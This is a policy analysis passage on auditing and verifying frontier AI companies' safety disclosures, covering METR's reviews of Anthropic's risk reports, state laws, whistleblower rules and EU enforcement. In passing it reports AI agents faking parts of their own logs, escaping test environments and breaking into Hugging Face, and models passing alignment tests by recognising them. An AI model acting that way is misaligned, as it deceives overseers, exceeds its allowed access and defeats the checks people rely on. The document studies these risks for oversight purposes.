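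An Illinois audit will probably fall between the two lowest assurance levels. It covers the whole company and includes unredacted documents, which is more than most current evaluations offer. But the auditor may have to rely on what the company says about its models, and the law does not require the report to state how much confidence readers should have in it. Auditors could state an assurance level voluntarily. Readers should be wary if auditors write "substantially complied" without explaining which of the company's claims they accepted without checking.

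### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and these reviews are the best public examples of outsiders judging a safety argument.

In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A larger problem was that the argument focused on full automation and overlooked the danger of research speeding up substantially before then.

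METR concluded that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report after the review. An auditor checking only whether Anthropic had published a risk report on time would have found nothing wrong.

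The October review dealt with a harder subject, misalignment, which is the danger that a model will act on aims its developers did not intend. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers it in more than 60 pages. The argument consists of eight claims, grouped here by topic.

| Subject | What Anthropic claims | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly | The models, with time and tools to draw out what they can do |
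| Disposition | Known misalignment should do little harm; severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely if it would affect the model in all situations, and should do little harm if it appears only in some | Training records and full transcripts of alignment tests |
| Safeguards | Anthropic would probably prevent a catastrophe from most kinds of misalignment, but is less sure about severe hidden misalignment that affects all situations | Access to the monitors, and permission to try to evade them |
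| Completeness | Anthropic has considered enough threats, and nobody is likely to have built a dangerous aim into a model on purpose | Security records and interviews with staff |

METR had very little of what the last column lists. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". They could examine the reasoning and read passages withheld from the public, but they could not test the models or observe the monitors in operation.

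Anthropic's claim that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe hidden misalignment in all situations shows what examining the reasoning involves. Anthropic supports the claim with four weaker judgements, based on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, the way it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Each judgement alone supports only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason.

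The arithmetic is simple. If a sound model always passes a test, then

odds of a flaw after a pass = odds before × chance that a flawed model passes

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of a hidden flaw (odds of 1 to 4) and that a flawed model passes a given test a quarter of the time. After one pass, the odds of a flaw fall to 1 to 16, or 5.9%. After a second pass on an independent test, they fall to 1 to 64, or 1.5%. But if a flawed model passes the first test by recognising that it is a test, it may well pass the second the same way. In that case the second pass adds no evidence, and the chance of a flaw stays at 5.9%. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being tested more often than it believes, so this problem could affect its argument.

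Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low in July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

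Only an outsider with private access could have told the public about this last finding. Readers of the public report could not have known that the missing examples pointed in one direction. They still cannot see the examples, but they now know to trust the monitoring less.

Why METR agreed matters more than the fact that it agreed. If the models were safe because of good training and strong monitoring, a slightly more capable model would probably be safe too, but it might not be if they were safe mainly because they weren't capable of doing much damage. The review came out three months after the date its conclusion applied to, and leading developers can release several models in that time.

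Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues say that its feedback led to small changes in wording and method but did not alter their conclusions. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced better terms for later work. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that six METR staff now have access comparable to an employee's and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. It can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

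Deeper access gave the evaluators more information, but they could share less of it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, drew on the private report and a large amount of other internal data. METR again agreed that the risk had been low in July. Anthropic heavily redacted the study of research speed that came out the same day, so METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss to help readers allow for the redactions. Any audit contract should give the auditor the right to publish such a table, since without it readers cannot tell whether a conclusion has undisclosed support or none.

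### How audits go wrong

The best-known weakness of financial auditing is that the client chooses and pays the auditor. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after concealing large debts. In 2002, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act barred auditors of American public companies from selling many kinds of consulting to the same clients, required the partner in charge to change every five years, and gave a committee of independent directors the power to hire the auditor. The Illinois act contains none of these rules. It bans making the auditor's pay depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes to get next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

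There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are paid affects what they report. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test another system at some factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for one pollutant were over the limit, while independent checks found that 59% were. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made several changes together, it is hard to know which had the most effect.

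Illinois could copy much of this. Large developers must already pay the state agency their share of the cost of administering the act. The legislature could add auditors' fees to that charge and let the agency assign the auditors. With only a handful of companies to audit, the administrative burden would be small.

An auditor can also depend on a client for things other than money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the independence rules for accountants. Gyges also points out that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given them. Anthropic's chief executive,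 Dario Amodei, had compared the arrangement to bank supervisors working alongside a bank's employees, but those supervisors have legal authority.

The criticism about authority is the strongest. METR said publicly that an Anthropic report was far from adequate, which is more than a captured auditor would do, so the flat "no" goes too far. But METR could not make Anthropic improve the report or delay a model. Everyone involved knows that if Anthropic ended the arrangement after a harsh review, METR would lose the access that makes its work valuable.

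Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others. In December 2025, Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic to sell services built on Claude. Accenture may not depend on Anthropic financially, since the partnership is a small part of its business, but under a law written like Sarbanes–Oxley the partnership would at least raise the question of whether Accenture is independent.

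A narrow scope can make an audit misleading even if the auditor is honest. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and said so, but someone who reads only a headline about an "independent investigation" would not know that. The source of the evidence also matters. Before the German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, its auditor, EY, had for years accepted documents about €1.9 billion in Asian bank accounts without getting proper confirmation from the bank. The money probably never existed. An AI auditor should similarly take logs directly from the system that produced them, rather than rely on a summary by the team under review. Even that may not be enough, since OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own logs, a problem financial auditors rarely face with accounting software.

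Qualified auditors are scarce. Six METR staff now work at a single company, and the White House timetable requires six companies to hire auditors at the same time. The timetable was announced on the evening of 3 December and left about 19 working days before the deadline, fewer than the 20 that the EU Code gives as an example for a public call for evaluators. The companies had known since September that they would need auditors, but a firm still looking in late December will probably take whoever is available. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes accreditation, partnerships between specialist firms, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. The waiting periods would improve independence but worsen the shortage, because developers employ so many of the experts.

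The lack of an agreed standard is probably the hardest problem. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, thinks people are discussing audits as if the science were more advanced than it is. She notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that companies do not make standardised safety claims that someone could cleanly verify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark only because it learned to pass during training.

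In Illinois, auditors will judge an AI company mainly against its own framework, however vague its promises, whereas financial auditors can use detailed rules that the company did not write. Companies can also change their standards between audits. Anthropic included new thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons in the same August report in which it assessed its models. Such changes may be justified, but an auditor should report the result under both the old and new thresholds.

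Auditors also need oversight. Sarbanes–Oxley created a public board to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Its staff estimated that 46% of the audits they examined in 2023 had serious deficiencies, usually because the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. That figure includes many small firms, and the rate for the four largest was about 26%. The inspectors deliberately choose riskier audits, so the rates for all audits are probably lower. Even so, these deficiencies occurred in a profession with established standards and decades of practice. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

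Such an inspector would need records of the audit. American firms that audit listed companies must keep their working papers for seven years. Illinois lets a developer forbid its auditor from taking notes or keeping copies, which protects secrets but could leave no record of how the auditor reached a conclusion. Storing the working papers on the developer's premises, sealed to everyone but the auditor and the state, would protect the secrets almost as well.

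### Objections and replies

Developers worry most that audits will expose their secrets. An auditor who learns how a company trains its models keeps that knowledge after the audit, and rivals and foreign spies would value it. Anthropic cites both malicious use and commercial sensitivity as reasons for keeping information from the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* responds that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to attack their systems. This response is persuasive for compliance audits, which need few research secrets, but less so for a full review of a safety argument, where the most informative evidence may also be the most valuable to a competitor. The best solution for such reviews is to show that evidence to a few named people on site.

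Another objection is that audits are premature and will produce false confidence. Cotra's concerns support this, though she thinks verification by outsiders will be valuable in the long run and mainly wants companies to open more of their evidence to scrutiny. EconoTimes quoted Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, as saying that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. But METR found the miscounted survey answer and the gap in Anthropic's reasoning without any agreed standard. Auditors can do useful work now by explaining which parts of an argument are sound and which are not, though nobody can yet honestly certify that a model is safe.

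Cost and delay are weaker objections. The Illinois requirement applies only to companies with over $500 million in revenue, and a company does not have to finish an audit before releasing a model. Duplication could become a bigger nuisance as more governments add rules. A developer may soon have one auditor for Illinois, another for the White House and a set of outside testers for the EU, all asking for similar records. Regulators could reduce the burden by accepting the same evidence, but still require separate conclusions on whether the model is dangerous, whether the company obeyed the law and whether its safety argument is sound.

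## Checking that disclosures are true: redactions, whistleblowers, investigations and penalties

Illinois is the only state that will require an outside audit, starting in 2028. Until then, anyone who suspects that a disclosure is false or incomplete must read it closely, hope that an employee speaks up, or persuade a regulator to investigate. The European Commission has strong investigative powers, but officials in the three states have much weaker ones.

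### Reading a redacted report

SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it publishes under the law, but only where "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years. New York and Illinois have the same rules, and Illinois also requires developers to keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

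Developers don't need approval to redact a document, and none of the three acts gives officials an express right to read the full text of a published document. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's 2025 bill would have let the Attorney General see a developer's unredacted safety protocol on request. It would also have made developers keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The amended law contains neither rule. But New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) allows the new state office to consider rules on "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office", so the office might be able to ask for full copies.

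The quality of the justification matters a great deal. A company might write:

> Redacted for security reasons.

Or it might write:

> We removed two sentences on how our monitor detects tampering, because an intruder could use them to evade it. The risk rating in this section does not depend on them.

With the second version, a reader can judge whether the reason fits and how much the missing text matters. These questions help with any redacted report:

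- Does the reason suit the passage? A training method may be a trade secret, but the number of trials in a test rarely is.
- Does a published conclusion rest on hidden evidence? If so, readers have only the company's opinion.
- Could the company have given a range, a rounded figure or a delayed one?
- Has an independent person read the full text? METR could warn the public that the examples Anthropic had withheld made its monitoring look weaker.
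- Does the company reveal the same fact elsewhere, for example in a system card or an earlier version of the report?
- What is missing without any mark?

A transparency report only has to summarize the developer's risk assessments, so the developer can leave an awkward result out of the summary without making a redaction it would have to explain. A report with no redactions may therefore be less complete than one with many.

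### False, misleading and incomplete statements

SB 53 bars frontier developers from saying anything materially false or misleading about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. For large developers, the ban also covers what they say about following their safety frameworks. It extends beyond the documents the law requires to blog posts, interviews and the confidential summaries that go to the state. New York and Illinois have the same ban.

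The exception for good faith applies only if the statement was also reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its new model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. If the executives sincerely believe this but nobody has tested it, they are acting in good faith but probably not reasonably. If thorough tests supported the claim but a later discovery disproves it, the exception should protect the company.

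The case is harder if the safety team knew the tests had gone wrong but the person who wrote the announcement did not, because the law does not specify whose knowledge counts. A careful company would record who checked each public safety claim and what evidence they had at the time.

Statements that are true but incomplete are also hard to prosecute. Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This was literally accurate, but its private central estimate was just below two. A prosecutor would have to prove that the wording misled readers on a point that mattered to catastrophic risk, which seems unlikely to succeed. A company takes even less risk by saying nothing, because the ban covers only statements. But a large developer that leaves a required summary out of its transparency report commits a separate violation by failing to publish a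 compliant document.

### Whistleblowers in California

Outsiders rarely know what staff believed when the company made a claim, so enforcing the ban depends heavily on employees. The special protections in California's SB 53 apply only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition clearly includes people who test models for dangerous abilities or respond to incidents. It probably excludes an engineer who trains the models and a salesperson who notices that a published claim is false. It also seems to exclude contractors and outside evaluators, and it does not mention former employees.

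California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report suspected violations of the law. SB 53 goes further by protecting covered employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. This matters because SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, so a company can create serious danger without violating it. The danger may come from any foundation model, including one too small to count as a frontier model.

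The protections cover reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and other covered employees with authority to investigate. They do not cover reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports and internal-use summaries and might be the first to recognise a false one. An employee who reports a violation to that office would have to rely on the general law. Disclosures to journalists are also not covered, so the provisions do not protect anyone who talked to Axios about unreleased models.

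A developer may not use a contract or policy to prevent protected reports. Until 2024, OpenAI had exit agreements under which departing staff could have lost vested equity for criticising the company.

Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for anyone the report accuses. A company will need something like a web portal with case numbers to send updates to someone it cannot identify. Even then, anonymity will offer little protection if, for example, a report concerns a failed test that only three people knew about. Employees worried about this can use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline instead.

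The rules on proof favour the employee. Suppose a tester reports that a published result is false, and six weeks later the company dismisses the tester for poor performance. In court, the tester first has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal, though not necessarily the main one. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the tester anyway for legitimate and independent reasons.

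While the case continues, the court can order temporary relief, such as keeping the tester in the job. It must consider whether the dismissal might frighten colleagues into silence. If the tester wins, the court can make the company pay the tester's legal fees.

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised information about these disclosures. It should give the first indication of whether employees are using the law.

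### Whistleblowers elsewhere

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, but the state's general labour law covers former employees and many independent contractors. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public even if the employer has broken no law. A contractor who discovers a false safety claim may therefore have better protection in New York than in California. However, New York does not require companies to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

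Illinois copies California's definition of a covered employee and also protects reports to the state's emergency management agency. Both the Illinois act and California's SB 53 require an anonymous channel with monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine cites this requirement as a reason the Illinois rules are stronger. The Illinois act is weaker in court because it has no equivalent of California's clauses on the burden of proof, legal fees and temporary relief. An employee would have to seek those under the state's general Whistleblower Act.

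The Illinois General Assembly's text also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employees' reports from public-records requests if they were made under Section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislators intended, but the legislature should correct the error before employees start to rely on the exemption in January.

The EU's AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive to reports that the Act has been violated. The directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. If a whistleblower shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for other reasons. The directive can also protect someone who goes public, for instance after the authorities have failed to act.

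The AI Office has accepted anonymous tips since November 2025. But member states apply the EU whistleblower directive through their own laws, so it may not do much to protect an employee fired in San Francisco.

### What regulators can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. The AI Act also allows it to fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company that repeats a false public claim to the Commission therefore risks a separate penalty.

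Under its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the European Commission can ask for the weights and source code of a model it is evaluating and the infrastructure that runs it, and can inspect and change the model's internal state during a test. It can request every level of access that the developer's employees have, and more if necessary. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing, which stops the company from learning which tests matter to the regulator and preparing for them.

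Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission also assesses their independence by considering any contract they have had with the developer, or with another developer, in at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out many of the people who know these models best.

The Commission can use these powers without first opening formal proceedings. In an urgent case, if it has provisionally found a violation and there is a risk of serious harm, it can keep a model off the market before proceedings begin.

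The Commission's procedure also lets it require a company in formal proceedings to justify each claim of confidentiality, supply a version of the document with the secrets removed, and briefly describe each cut. If the company does not comply, the Commission may assume that the document contains no secrets. It can also overrule a claim after giving the company at least a week's notice. The state laws have no comparable check, although the procedure applies to the Commission's case files and not to the summaries that companies publish.

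The main limit is probably staff. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported that the safety team had 40 people before the new powers took effect. They have to oversee developers that can each assign far more staff to a single model. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

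SB 53 gives California officials no power to inspect a company, test its models or demand its records. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the act does not require companies to answer the office's questions.

The Attorney General could probably also subpoena the unredacted version of a framework before filing a lawsuit, because California's general government code lets heads of state departments issue subpoenas when they investigate matters within their responsibility. This is one practical reason for the five-year retention rule. However, a subpoena for documents would not let the state's experts test a model.

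New York's office has broader powers. Large developers must file a disclosure statement containing "all the information required by the office", and the office can add reporting duties by rule. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's law gives its agency no comparable rulemaking power. The New York act also requires each company to name a contact person responsible for "receiving inquiries" from officials, but it does not expressly require the company to answer them. The state's Attorney General can separately subpoena records when investigating repeated or persistent illegality by a business.

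Illinois requires the same kind of disclosure statement, renewed every year instead of every two, but its officials have no general power to add reporting duties by rule. They can ask for the auditor's report, but only with the developer's redactions. The public-records exemption mentions unredacted reports and auditors' working papers that "come into the possession" of the state, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some of these, although the act doesn't specify how.

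### What a violation costs

The table applies the maximum penalties to a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue.

| Regime | Maximum | Share of revenue | Maximum for ten violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.002% | $10 million |
| New York | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 0.002%, then 0.006% | $28 million |
| Illinois | As in New York | 0.002%, then 0.006% | $28 million |
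| EU | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3%, or $1.5 billion | No fixed amount per violation |

The company would take in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. The EU's maximum fine equals 11 days of the company's revenue, or 1,500 times the largest penalty available in California. Even if all three states imposed the maximum for the same ten violations, the total would be $66 million, or 0.13% of annual revenue.

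SB 53 does not specify how courts should count a violation that continues over time. If a false statement stays on a company's website for 100 days, a California court could treat it as one violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million, or as 100 violations, with penalties of up to $100 million. New York and Illinois expressly set a daily penalty of $1,000 for failing to file a disclosure statement or correct false information in it, but they set no daily penalty for false safety claims. This suggests that the larger penalties for those claims do not accumulate daily.

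The penalty clauses in all three states apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model and lies about its dangers has broken the law, but it faces no penalty under these clauses. California's Attorney General might sue it under the state's unfair competition law, which provides for injunctions and up to $2,500 per violation, since SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place. Nobody knows whether a court would accept this. In the EU, the company's maximum fine would be the fixed €15 million, because 3% of its revenue is only $12 million.

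In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties. New York and Illinois also specify that their laws give private parties no right to sue over violations. A watchdog group that finds a false statement can publicise it and file a complaint, but cannot sue the company under these acts.

### Enforcement so far

New York and Illinois cannot penalise anyone until their laws take effect on 1 January 2027. In California, the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex has led to no public legal outcome, though a non-public inquiry could be under way.

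The Commission has been more active, but by early December it had not announced formal proceedings. It first used its powers in August, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The agent attacks then drew closer attention to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but Constantin reports that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

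On 9 October, the Act's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting about models escaping control and becoming harder to monitor, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page. The Commission's questions to the two companies cover similar issues. According to Uuk's newsletter, it asked about the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments and security. The Commission also wants to know about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor.

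On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc adds that the decision could slip to January. Officially, the Commission is still assessing the companies' replies.

An investigation would face two legal obstacles. The first is that the Act exempts research, and the agents escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could still treat the escapes as evidence that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal research. The second is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, before the Commission could impose fines, so the Commission may have to identify a failure that continued after 2 August. It has time to investigate, because it can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct ended.

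## What disclosure can and cannot achieve as a policy instrument

The three state laws penalise false statements and broken promises but set no minimum level of safety, so a developer could tell the whole truth about a dangerous model and go on using it. The laws reduce risk only if disclosure leads somebody to act differently.

### From a report to a safer model

Supporters of disclosure expect it to work in four steps. A developer produces information about a risk. Someone able to act on the information reads and understands it. That person then acts, for example by refusing to buy the model or by demanding better safeguards. The developer changes its conduct in response, or does so earlier because it expects that reaction. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) describes a similar cycle in laws on subjects from car safety to corporate finance, and argues that disclosure works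 best when the information fits into decisions people already make. Diners can use a hygiene grade when choosing a restaurant, but few people regularly make decisions that a 240-page system card would help with.

Disclosure can fail before anyone outside the company is involved. The developer may have run the wrong test, or avoided looking for a problem that it would then have to report. The model may also have behaved well because it detected that it was being tested.

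Readers may misunderstand the information that developers disclose. In Anthropic's virology trial, biologists using Mythos made an average of 4.3 fatal errors. A specialist can interpret that figure, but most legislators, customers and emergency planners cannot. Rival developers probably understand such reports best and may respond by rushing to match the abilities described in them.

Even a reader who understands the danger may be unable to act on it. Customers can avoid a released model but not one the developer uses only internally. Investors can sell their shares but may not want to, because a model that finds thousands of software flaws is also a valuable product. California's Office of Emergency Services cannot inspect a model or order a company to stop using it. Security teams are better placed because they can protect their own systems whatever the developer does.

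Finally, the developer may respond by improving a published score without making the model much safer, or by promising less in its next framework.

These failures compound. If the steps are roughly independent, the chance that a disclosure reduces risk is the product of the chances that each step succeeds:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

If each of the four steps has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed, P, is 41%. Perfect information would raise P only to 51%. If the chance that anyone acts is just 10%, P cannot exceed 10%, however good the report is. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the laws are weakest where readers can't act on what they learn. For models that a developer uses only internally, giving some reader the power to act would probably do more good than adding detail to the reports.

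Disclosure can also change what a company does before anyone reads what it publishes. To write a safety framework, a company has to decide who will test its models and what would count as a bad result. Outsiders can rarely observe this effect. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 may be an example, because its framework probably contributed to the decision and no customer or official had to intervene.

### Restaurants and toxic chemicals

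Researchers have studied some older disclosure rules closely. One of the best-known examples of a rule that worked comes from Los Angeles County, which began giving restaurants a hygiene grade to display in the window in January 1998. An inspection score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. They reported in 2003 that hygiene scores had risen, diners had become more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20%.

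The estimate for illness depended on a comparison of two changes:

effect of grades = change in Los Angeles − change elsewhere in California

Suppose illness fell by 25% in Los Angeles and by 5% elsewhere. The grades would appear to have caused 20 percentage points of the fall in Los Angeles. That conclusion is sound only if nothing else affected Los Angeles differently in those years.

A 2019 reanalysis by Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader concluded that something other than the restaurant grades had caused the 20% drop in illness. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades were introduced, so illness there was already unusually high. They found the same apparent improvement in other southern counties, none of which had changed their grading. When they added more hospital data and a separate set of records on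 reported illnesses, the 20% reduction did not hold up.

The grades may still have made kitchens cleaner. But higher scores are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because inspectors may have marked more generously once a single point could decide whether a restaurant got an A. The reanalysis is a reason not to judge AI disclosure laws by whether companies' scores improve.

Restaurants should also be an easier case for disclosure than AI. Los Angeles inspectors checked kitchens in person against an existing hygiene code and could close a dangerous one, so the grades publicised the results of binding regulation. SB 53 has no code of safe practice, no inspectors and no power to close anything.

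The Toxics Release Inventory is more like AI disclosure, because companies report on themselves. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Such crises helped bring disclosure laws into mainstream American policy, according to *An Unlikely Policy Innovation*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure*. Factories must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, but the reporting law doesn't limit the amount.

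Reported releases fell by more than 40% in roughly the first decade. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found in 1997 that the companies whose share prices fell most when the figures were published went on to cut their reported emissions more than others in their industry. All four steps seem to have worked, with investors acting on the figures.

However, in 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the companies' reports with readings from government air monitors, which did not always record similar falls. They also checked the figures against Benford's law, which describes a pattern found in many sets of real measurements: about 30% of the numbers begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. For lead and nitric acid, the monitors' readings fitted this pattern but the companies' figures did not, which suggests that some factories were guessing or misreporting.

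Air monitors also pick up pollution from other sources, so their readings were unlikely to match the reports exactly. But the researchers could at least compare the reports with independent readings. State officials have no equivalent of an air monitor for AI. They also have no common unit like pounds of lead, since two developers' hacking scores may come from tests of quite different difficulty.

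### What the AI indices measure

Two regular indices track what AI developers disclose and how they manage risk. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In the December 2025 edition, they scored 13 companies on 100 one-point indicators covering how each company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. Some companies supplied their own reports, and the researchers compiled the rest from public information.

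The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just over 40 in 2025. Some of the 2025 drop came from tougher indicators and the addition of low-scoring companies, but several companies scored in earlier years also did much worse. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happens after release. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

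The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. For its December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. They relied on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. The table covers the companies that appear in both indices.

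| Company | Transparency, May 2024 | Transparency, December 2025 | Safety, December 2024 | Safety, July 2025 | Safety, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google | 47 | 41 | D+ | C– | C |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | F | D | D |
| xAI | Not scored | 14 | D– | D | D |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 | Not graded | F | D |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 26 | Not graded | Not graded | D– |

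The transparency scores fell while the safety grades rose. Changes in both scoring methods may explain part of this, but the results are also compatible, because a company can publish a better safety framework while disclosing less about its training data. SB 53 may encourage this, since it requires companies to publish a framework but not to disclose information about their training data or the amount of computing power they use.

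Both indices have limits as evidence. Transparency scores are a poor guide to catastrophic risk, since IBM leads by a wide margin with models well behind the frontier. The safety grades depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal, so a careful but secretive developer may score badly. The Future of Life Institute also advocates its own position, although outside experts assign the grades. Both December 2025 editions came out before SB 53 took effect, so they can only provide a baseline for judging the law.

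No company in the safety index earned better than a D for existential safety, which includes its plans for keeping control of AI more capable than people. The institute had reported the same result in July 2025. Publicity had let outsiders see how weak the plans were, but the experts still thought them weak five months later.

### The case for starting with disclosure

People who favour disclosure as the starting point think governments don't yet know enough to write good safety rules. Anthropic took this view in July 2025, when it proposed requiring the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and system cards, with penalties for lying about them. It argued that rigid standards would be counterproductive because methods for testing models can become outdated within months. CSIS notes that Anthropic offered the proposal as a model for legislators at any level of government, and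 finds it surprising that the proposal omitted measures to protect model weights.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A recent example supports this argument. A legislature that had written Anthropic's older tests of automated AI research into law would have needed new ones by April 2026, when the Mythos model passed them.

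Supporters also argue that disclosure rules are easier to pass. CSIS observes that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones close to what companies already did became law. In California, SB 1047 was vetoed, but SB 53 became law with a framework requirement. Disclosure also leaves room to correct mistakes, because a state can add a question to a form more easily than it can undo a standard that companies have built their products around.

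The argument assumes that disclosure will produce the knowledge needed to write better rules, and the evidence for that is mixed. Facts about AI agents escaping from test environments have clearly influenced policy in 2026, and OpenAI now supports California bills it had previously declined to endorse. But most of those facts came from voluntary announcements, a victim and journalists. California's first annual digest of incidents is not due until 2027.

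Disclosure also has to be followed by further action. The Massive Data Institute at Georgetown University warns against treating California's disclosure laws as a ceiling, and describes two of the three it examines as retreats from stricter regulation. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, says that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will matter well beyond the state. If state officials ask for reports with few details, legislators elsewhere will learn little from them.

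### The case for binding standards

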